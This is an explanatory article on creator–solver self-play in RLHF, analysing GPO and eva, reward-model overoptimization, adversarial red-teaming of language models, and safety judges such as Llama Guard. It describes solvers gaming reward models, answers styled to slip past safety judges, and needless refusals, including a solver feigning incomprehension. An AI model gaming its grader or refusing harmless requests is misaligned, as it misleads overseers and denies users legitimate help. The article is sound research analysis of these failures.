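# Creator–solver games in RLHF: using a prompt-writing adversary to expose weaknesses in reward models and alignment

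## Reward models, training prompts and the two-player game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually fix the set of questions, or prompts, before training starts. In a creator–solver game, one player, the creator, produces new prompts during training that target the language model's current weaknesses. The language model is the other player, the solver, and trains on those prompts. The game can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to write a prompt for. But both players learn from the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones, as readily as from the correct ones.

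### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard RLHF sequence in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then generates two answers to each of many prompts, and human labelers mark the one they prefer. For example, if the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" and the answers are "23" and "27", a labeler who picks "23" produces one preference pair.

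The next step fits a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability: people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the labelers' actual choices:

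$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model gives "23" a score of 2 and "27" a score of 1, it assigns a probability of 0.73 to the labeler's choice of "23", and the loss on this pair is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores towards the labelers' order.

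The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. This is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it may not be for a creator rewarded for finding prompts with low scores, because the loss doesn't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another.

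The last step trains the language model, or policy, $\pi$ by reinforcement learning to maximize expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the prompt set and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the reference model answers "23" 20 percent of the time and "27" the other 80 percent. Training with $\beta=1$ raises "23" to 40 percent, while the weaker penalty of $\beta=0.2$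 raises it to 97 percent. If the reward model had the two scores backwards, training with $\beta=0.2$ would instead push the wrong answer above 99 percent.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does not protect against unfamiliar prompts, because it compares two distributions of answers to the same prompt and does not measure how much that prompt differs from the reward model's training data.

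Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so developers can put this reward into the loss above and train the language model on preference pairs as a classification problem, without reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. But DPO still needs preference pairs, and a prompt that a creator has just written has none. Creator–solver systems that use DPO therefore still need a reward model to score several answers to each new prompt, so that the best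 can be paired with the worst.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The proxy reward is the number that the reward model returns. The true reward is the quality that this number is supposed to measure, which nobody observes directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two diverge. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

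The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=a/2b$, and optimization beyond that point lowers the gold model's score. The curve fitted on values of $n$ up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

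Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty helped less than its rationale suggests. It acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold judge is also a model, and its labels have no human noise, so the experiment shows how one learned scorer fails to stand in for another. The effect could be larger or smaller with human judges.

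Later work has asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that a prompt makes relevant, a rough measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A larger KL budget is wasted, or harmful, unless the number of comparisons grows exponentially with it. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely as $M$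 went from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, the data grew 500-fold while $\sqrt{\log M}$ rose by about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

The problem persists with DPO. Aouad and colleagues note that in 2024 other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models reduces the effect.

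The theorem does not apply directly to a creator–solver game, because it assumes that prompts are independent of the rewards and the comparison data, whereas a creator picks prompts based on how they score. Its formula still suggests that prompts far from the preference data behave like prompts with a small $p$, which lowers the ceiling. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the reward model as a fixed oracle in its creator–solver system. It acknowledges that the creator can generate prompts outside the reward model's familiar range, and that the reward model would then need further training.

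### What a fixed prompt set leaves out

The RLHF objective averages over the prompt set $D$, which can hide failures. A kind of prompt that is missing from $D$ contributes nothing to training, however badly the model handles it. A rare kind contributes little. If the model fails on 50 prompts out of 10,000, fixing all 50 moves the average by at most half a percent of the scoring range. Even a common prompt stops contributing once every answer the model samples for it earns the same score, because there is no better answer to learn from.

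In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) conclude that the prompt set should change during training as the model's weaknesses change. Ye and colleagues report some support for this from experiments in which longer training on the original prompts did not match the gains from newly created prompts.

*Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) describes a conversation as a game in which one player writes prompts and the other responds. If the prompt-writer's behavior is fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem, which is RLHF. If the prompt-writer also learns, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

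In each round of the game, the creator writes a batch of prompts, the solver samples several answers to each, and the reward model scores them. An update then makes the solver's higher-scoring answers more likely. The same scores determine the creator's reward, and the creator shifts towards the kind of prompt that produced the highest reward. In the next round, it writes prompts for a slightly different solver. The table shows invented scores for one small batch.

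| Prompt | Scores of four answers | Mean | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a prime number between 20 and 30 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| List every prime number between 100 and 130 | 1.9, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Which prime between 20 and 30 am I thinking of? | −0.9, −1.0, −1.0, −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The creator's reward largely determines which prompts the solver trains on. The solver can learn most from the request to list the primes, because one of its answers was much better than the others. Ye and colleagues' system rewards the creator for the gap between good and bad answers, so its creator would choose the primes request. A creator rewarded for low scores, as in Zheng and colleagues' system, would choose the guessing game instead.

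### Two kinds of self-play

Unlike the creator–solver game, "self-play" in the RLHF literature is often symmetric, meaning that both players write responses to a prompt that neither of them chose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Each player's payoff is the probability that its response wins, and the goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

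The symmetric game addresses a weakness of giving each answer a single score. Munos and colleagues imagine a population with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle: the second answer beats the first in two out of three comparisons, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A Bradley–Terry reward model has to rank the answers, so a tiny imbalance in the population makes the trained model give one answer every time. The Nash equilibrium mixes the three in roughly equal shares. Later work has concentrated on whether such training converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method does, finds a possible instability in it, and proposes a stabilized version.

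None of this changes the prompts. In asymmetric self-play, which includes creator–solver games, one player sets tasks and the other carries them out, so the training distribution itself changes. A better preference model, or another improvement to the symmetric game, could make the judging in an asymmetric game more faithful, but it would not find prompts missing from the training set.

### Where the game came from

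Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced the asymmetric game with two agents named Alice and Bob. Alice acts in an environment and stops, and Bob must then either undo what she did or repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma t_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

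where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Alice gains when Bob is slow, but pays for her own time, so her best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. The experiments used grid worlds, simulated control problems and the video game *StarCraft*. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, took the game to a simulated robot arm at OpenAI. Alice rearranged objects on a table and earned 5 points if Bob failed to reproduce the arrangement. Bob went on to handle tasks absent from his training, such as setting a table and stacking blocks.

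Plappert and colleagues could reward Alice for Bob's failures because Alice had just reached each goal herself, which proved it was possible. When Bob failed, her movements also served as a demonstration for him. A language model can write a question without showing that it can be answered. The question may have no answer, and if it has one, the model may not be able to give it.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with impossible tasks in another way. They trained an agent to navigate mazes that an adversary designed. When the adversary's goal was simply to minimize the agent's reward, it built mazes whose exits no one could reach. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and pays the adversary the difference between the two agents' results:

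$$\text{regret}=U(\text{second agent})-U(\text{agent in training})$$

Neither agent can solve an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for making one. It has to find mazes that are hard for the agent in training but that the second agent can solve. The difference between the two agents' rewards approximates true regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward obtained, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the second agent performs. PAIRED also has an advantage over RLHF because the simulator can check whether an agent has reached the exit. When a reward model supplies both rewards, a large difference can mean that one answer is much better or that the reward model greatly overrates it.

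The other precursor is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before users do. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Without special training, the model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 percent drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40 percent, but the model largely repeated one trick, with 78 percent of the questions in that run containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues also warn that a flawed classifier raises false alarms and, worse, misses real failures. Missed failures are a particular problem for a creator, because it gets no signal to return to a prompt where a bad answer received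 a good score.

That study searched for faults without retraining the chatbot. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, trained both the adversary and its target. In each round the adversarial model wrote prompts resembling its earlier successes, and the target model answered them. If a safety reward model gave an answer a low score, the prompt counted as a successful attack and became a training example for the adversary. Answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training examples for the target. After four rounds the target's rate of unsafe answers on adversarial tests had fallen by as much as 84.7 percent, while its performance on ordinary instructions stayed roughly stable. Both models learned by imitating selected examples, without reinforcement learning, so MART closely resembles the later games but is not the first of them.

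Later work applies the same structure to problems with definite answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) traces its method to Alice and Bob. The creator writes arithmetic and algebra problems and earns a reward when the solver's sampled answers neither all agree nor all differ. The solver earns a reward for matching the majority answer. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79 to 95 percent, although no one supplied correct answers during training. If the majority answer is wrong, however, the reward reinforces the mistake.

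### Three kinds of failure

When a creator reports a failure, it has found only an answer that the reward model scored low. The low score may mean that the solver is weak. For example, the solver may leave out 113 when asked for every prime between 100 and 130. The low score is then correct, and more practice on similar prompts should help.

The reward model may instead be wrong. The solver lists all six primes, but the reward model ranks that answer below a longer, more confident one that includes 119, which is 7 times 17. Training the solver on this prompt teaches it the reward model's error, and a creator rewarded for such prompts will produce more of them.

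Or the prompt may be bad. No amount of training will tell the solver which prime number someone has in mind.

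## A creator trained to make the reward as low as possible

The simplest way to train a creator is to reward it when the solver scores badly. Zheng and colleagues used this objective in their system, game-theoretical preference optimization (GPO). They tested it on safety, where the creator writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from the solver. They call the creator the adversarial agent and the solver the defensive agent, and both start as Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. A preprint appeared in June 2024, and a conference version with further experiments followed in November 2025.

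### The objective and the two updates

GPO defines one quantity, which the solver $\pi$ tries to raise and the creator $\mu$ tries to lower:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta_{\mathrm{div}}R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The creator is a probability distribution over prompts that replaces the fixed prompt set $D$. The diversity reward $R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)$ is higher when a prompt differs more from earlier ones, and $\beta_{\mathrm{div}}$ sets its weight. This term has a minus sign in $J$, so the creator, which is trained to minimize $J$, is rewarded for variety. The solver's answers do not affect $R_{\mathrm{div}}$, so the solver is trained only to score well. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

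In round $t$, each player trains against the other's previous version:

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_{t-1}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mu_t=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta_{\mathrm{div}}R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{t-1})$$

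Zheng and colleagues describe the creator's KL term as a limit on abrupt shifts, so it has to be a penalty. The published formula puts a minus sign before the term, which would reward the creator for drifting.

Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the creator supplies the solver's prompts, and the KL penalty compares the solver with its own previous version instead of the original fine-tuned model. With exact optimization, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from ordinary RLHF applies again in every round. After $T$ rounds it has grown to $e^{Tr/\beta}$, the same as in a single RLHF run with the much weaker penalty $\beta/T$. In the earlier prime-number example, five rounds at $\beta=1$ shift the probability of the answer "23" as much as a single run at $\beta=0.2$. The penalty therefore slows the solver's drift without limiting it, and a long game could over-optimize the reward model even if each round changed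 the solver only slightly.

In practice, GPO approximates these updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The solver trains for 200 steps, then the creator trains for 400 steps at twice the solver's learning rate, and the cycle repeats. The published training curves cover 800 steps, enough for one full cycle and a second round of solver training.

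The creator also has less freedom than in the formula, where $\mu$ can put weight on any prompt. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of harmful prompts rewritten by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. During reinforcement learning, it rewrote existing harmful prompts from a pool of 40,000, so it searched near a fixed collection.

### Why the creator needs a reward for variety

The solver does not change while the creator trains, so the creator's expected score is a weighted average of the solver's scores on individual prompts. That average is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest-scoring prompt. In the invented batch from the previous section, where the mean scores were 2.0, 0.6 and −1.0, that prompt is the guessing question.

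Zheng and colleagues analyze a simplified version of GPO that rewards the creator for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over prompts. With entropy weight $\eta$, the best creator writes each prompt with probability proportional to $e^{-V(x)/\eta}$, where $V(x)$ is the solver's mean score. If $\eta=1$, the creator in the example asks the guessing question 80 percent of the time, the listing question 16 percent and the easy question 4 percent.

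Experiments show the same collapse. In earlier work by Perez and colleagues, the question-writer's output converged on the word "invisible". In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), the prompt generator produced a very narrow range of prompts when a diversity term was removed from its reward, and some were just "would you" repeated. Without its diversity reward, GPO's creator turned a question about drugs and a question about explosives into nearly the same question about disposing of a body. A solver trained on such prompts mostly practices refusing the same request.

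GPO's two measures of variety come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a prompt-writer no reason to look for more successful prompts once it has found one. A stronger KL penalty adds variety but holds the writer close to a reference model that may be poor at finding failures. Extra randomness does not solve the problem either, because the writer can still keep drawing from the same few prompts. A reward for novelty shrinks each time the writer repeats itself, which pushes it toward new prompts. In tests where a small model extended movie reviews, this reward made the prompts much more varied without lowering the rate of toxic responses.

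In GPO, the diversity reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)=-\frac12\Big[\frac15\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}(x,n)+\sum_{x'\in X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $X$ contains all the prompts written so far. SelfBLEU measures how many runs of $n$ consecutive words the new prompt shares with earlier ones. The second term compares sentence embeddings $\phi$, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The two terms catch different kinds of repetition. "Which prime between 30 and 40 am I thinking of?" shares most of its wording with the earlier guessing question, so SelfBLEU penalizes it. "I have a prime in my head, somewhere in the twenties. What is it?" shares almost no wording, but its embedding would be close.

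The formula adds up the similarities instead of averaging them. Unless the code rescales the sum, the embedding term grows with the number of past prompts and soon outweighs SelfBLEU. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a later safety system that uses the same two measures, averages the similarities and compares new prompts only with earlier successful attacks.

Too much weight on variety would reward the creator for unusual prompts that the solver already handles well. Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10. All four produced a safer solver than ordinary RLHF, but a moderate weight worked best, and they used 5 in their main experiments. Newer methods still risk collapse, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the range of attacks alongside their success rate.

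### What the convergence theorem promises

Zheng and colleagues prove that the two players approach a Nash equilibrium. They measure the distance from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by changing its strategy alone:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu')$$

With suitable KL weights, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The proof bounds each player's average shortfall against its best fixed strategy, and the two shortfalls add up to the gap.

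This result holds for the average of all $T$ versions of each player. To use the averaged solver, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each answer. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), which seeks a guarantee for the final model in symmetric self-play, calls the storage and computation this requires prohibitive. GPO's practical version returns the final model, which Zheng and colleagues describe as more convenient.

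Players' average strategies can converge even when their current strategies never do. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a continuous-time version of the family of learning rules that the GPO proof uses. They proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available strategies, the players almost always keep returning close to where they started. In the standard example, Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The players' strategies circle the 50–50 equilibrium forever, although their average play approaches it. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) also describes cycling or divergence as common.

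The solver in the GPO theorem would avoid this cycling, but the assumptions that prevent it also make the theorem less informative. The proof assumes exact optimization and a solver that can choose its answers to each prompt separately. The highest-scoring answer to one prompt then doesn't depend on which other prompts the creator writes. In the proof's update formula, the solver moves towards that answer along the same path whatever the creator does.

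The theorem therefore cannot explain why a creator would help, so the benefit has to come from conditions that the proof leaves out. A real solver has a limited number of training steps, and a creator can focus them on the solver's weak spots. A real solver also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on one prompt can improve its answers to others. But shared parameters could also bring back the cycling, if training against new attacks undoes what the solver learned from old ones.

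The bound is also very loose for language models. The solver's part of the gap is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2\log|Y|/T}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers, and $T$ is the number of rounds. GPO allows answers of up to 512 tokens (word pieces), and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so $\log|Y|$ is about 5,300. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solver's part of the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below 1, after about 10,600 rounds. The true gap may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove this. The theorem also assumes that the diversity reward is a fixed function of the prompt, but in the experiments it changes as the list of past prompts grows.

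Even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee that the answers are good, because the reward model's scores define the game. The idealized solver ends up giving each prompt the answer that the reward model scores highest, whether or not that answer is right.

If we ignore variety, the equilibrium creator looks for the prompt $x$ with the smallest $\max_y r(x,y)$, a prompt where even the best answer scores badly. The main objection to minimizing reward is that questions nobody can answer fit this description, which is why some later creators maximize regret instead.

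This objective suits safety because a refusal scores well on nearly every harmful prompt, which leaves few prompts where no response can score well. The safety reward is also a probability, so scores on different prompts share a common scale, unlike those from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

### Results on harmful prompts

Zheng and colleagues trained on Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which collects people's attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot. They tested the solver on 2,000 held-out prompts from that dataset and on prompts from two datasets not used in training. These were 700 prompts from BeaverTails, which covers many sensitive topics, and 360 from ToxicChat that had drawn inappropriate or harmful answers from a public chatbot.

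A separate experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. They came from the Salad-Bench benchmark, and the test set contained types of attack that the creator had not seen in its initial training. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, so lower is safer.

| Solver | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench |
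|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 30.18 | 34.22 | 37.50 | 23.44 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.89 | 8.28 | 24.06 | 16.67 |
| GPO without diversity reward | 9.27 | 7.81 | 21.88 | 15.36 |
| GPO with diversity reward | 4.54 | 3.44 | 14.37 | 10.42 |

Most of GPO's improvement over RLHF appears only with the diversity reward. Without it, GPO beats RLHF by about three prompts on BeaverTails and seven or eight on ToxicChat, and the published figures have no error bars. Adding the diversity reward lowers the attack success rate by more than half on the Anthropic and BeaverTails prompts and by about 40 percent on the other two sets. Zheng and colleagues trained RLHF and GPO for the same total number of steps, so longer training does not explain the difference.

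The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the creator adapting. The comparison lacks an RLHF run on a fixed set of equally varied prompts, which would have helped to answer that. The conference version compares GPO with other defenses. SafeDecoding, which changes how a model selects words when it answers, had attack success rates of 7.76 percent on the Anthropic prompts, 6.92 percent on BeaverTails and 18.06 percent on ToxicChat. On all three, these rates were lower than those of GPO without the diversity reward but higher than those of GPO with it.

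### Attacks on other models

The trained creator can also be used to test other models. Zheng and colleagues had several creators rewrite the prompts in the three datasets, then sent the results to Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b-v1.5 and their own RLHF model. The next table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three target models, so a higher number here means a stronger creator. The last column scores the variety of the rewritten Anthropic prompts, where higher means more varied.

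| Source of prompts | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 15.88 | 16.15 | 21.15 | 0.91 |
| Creator, fine-tuned only | 10.10 | 10.05 | 9.59 | 0.95 |
| Creator trained in a single round | 37.72 | 38.07 | 32.63 | 0.52 |
| Single round, with diversity reward | 33.60 | 35.73 | 32.14 | 0.88 |
| GPO creator | 45.06 | 46.30 | 34.06 | 0.52 |
| GPO creator, with diversity reward | 48.57 | 52.50 | 40.73 | 0.70 |

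The diversity reward weakened the creator trained in a single round but strengthened GPO's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the single-round creator trained against a target that was too easy, so it never had to find prompts that were both varied and effective. GPO's creator faced a solver that had already improved, but traded away some variety, scoring 0.70 for diversity, compared with 0.88 for the single-round creator with the same kind of reward.

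Success against other models does not necessarily show that the creator found real weaknesses instead of quirks of one solver, because the targets are closely related. All three descend from Llama 2, and the initial fine-tuning of GPO's solver followed Vicuna's recipe, on 53,000 conversations from the same source. The three targets also had the same judge, so if a prompt leads several models to give a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags, the attack appears to transfer although none of the models has failed.

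### The grader and needless refusals

All these tests used Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier that is a version of Llama 2, to judge the answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and an attack counts as successful if the probability of "unsafe" exceeds one half. Zheng and colleagues do not name the classifier that produced the training rewards. They write that such rewards often come from Llama Guard or from classifiers trained on the ToxiGen dataset, and their appendix also describes training a reward model on human preferences. They use the name "safe reward" both in the training curves and for Llama Guard's score in the evaluation, so Llama Guard probably produced the training rewards too.

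If Llama Guard also judged the test answers, the results show that the solver learned to satisfy Llama Guard on new prompts, but not that a different judge would rate its answers as safe. A solver that found a style of harmful answer that Llama Guard overlooks would earn more reward in training and look safer in the test. The paper reports no human ratings that could distinguish such a solver from one that had become safer.

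*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested other safety judges and found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. If GPO did not change the true rate of unsafe answers, and Llama Guard judged the RLHF model's answers perfectly, then Llama Guard would have to miss 15 percent of the unsafe answers from GPO without the diversity reward to produce the fall from 10.89 to 9.27 percent. A change in style could cause a judge to miss that many.

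The fall to 4.54 percent would require the classifier to miss 58 percent, which is much harder to explain by style alone. But Eiras and colleagues also found that answers deliberately altered to fool judges got past some of them every time. Reinforcement learning against a classifier searches for answers that the classifier accepts, so it could have a larger effect than an accidental change in style.

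The creator's results have the opposite weakness, because a false alarm lowers the solver's score and so rewards the creator. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks safety judges against 6,442 human-verified examples, warns that a rise in reported attack success may come from attacks that exploit a judge's false alarms. It also says that developers usually validate these judges without allowing for the unusual text that attacks produce. GPO's alternating training produces such text on purpose. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also objects to the game's structure, arguing that attackers and defenders in safety training do not have exactly opposite interests.

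Zheng and colleagues did not measure needless refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The conference version adds MT-Bench, a set of ordinary multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The fine-tuned model scored 5.82, RLHF 6.11, GPO 6.02, and GPO with the diversity reward 6.22, so safety training did not damage ordinary conversation. But MT-Bench does not focus on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and a solver could refuse all of these without scoring worse on any of the safety tests. In one published example, the solver trained without the diversity reward replied that it did not understand a plainly worded question about disposing of a body. A safety classifier would probably rate that reply as safe as an honest refusal.

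## A creator that seeks a large gap between good and bad answers

Outside safety training, a creator rewarded for low scores is more likely to settle on questions that nobody can answer, because ordinary requests have no all-purpose reply like a refusal. Ye and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, raise this objection to GPO and propose a creator that looks for prompts on which the solver sometimes does well and sometimes badly.

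They call the system eva, short for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play, and also presented it at NeurIPS in 2024 as *Evolving Alignment via Creator-Solver Games*. A later version, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML and includes a form of training in which the creator writes new prompts after every step.

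### Regret instead of low reward

For each prompt, eva samples six answers from the solver and scores them with the reward model. The table extends the invented batch of prime-number prompts to six scores each. The last column gives each prompt's chance of selection if the creator draws one prompt with probability proportional to the gap between the prompt's highest and lowest scores.

| Prompt | Scores of six answers | Mean | Best minus worst | Chance of selection |
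|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a prime number between 20 and 30 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 8% |
| List every prime number between 100 and 130 | 1.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Which prime between 20 and 30 am I thinking of? | −0.9, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 8% |

The guessing question has the lowest mean, but the solver can learn little from its six answers beyond which evasion the reward model scores slightly higher. The score of 1.9 on the request to list the primes shows that the solver can already produce a good list, but not reliably.

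The gap stands in for regret, which for a solver $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{\star}(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi^{\star}$ is the best policy under the RLHF objective. The solver trains to minimize regret, and the creator tries to maximize it. Regret is low on an impossible question because even $\pi^{\star}$ scores badly, and low on an easy one because the solver already does about as well as $\pi^{\star}$. The 2024 preprint reverses the two terms, which makes regret negative, so a creator that maximized it would look for prompts the solver had already mastered. The ICML version corrects the sign.

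Regret is also easier to compare across prompts than a mean score, because taking a difference cancels any constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model has added to all its scores on one prompt.

Nobody knows $\pi^{\star}$, so eva estimates regret from the six sampled answers $y_1,\dots,y_6$. Ye and colleagues call the estimate informativeness:

$$\mathrm{info}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i)$$

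PAIRED needed a second agent to show what was achievable in a maze. The solver's own best attempt does this in eva, so no other model has to be trained. For continuous training, Ye and colleagues subtract the mean score rather than the worst one. Subtracting the mean is closer to the definition of regret, but they chose between the two based on which worked better in experiments.

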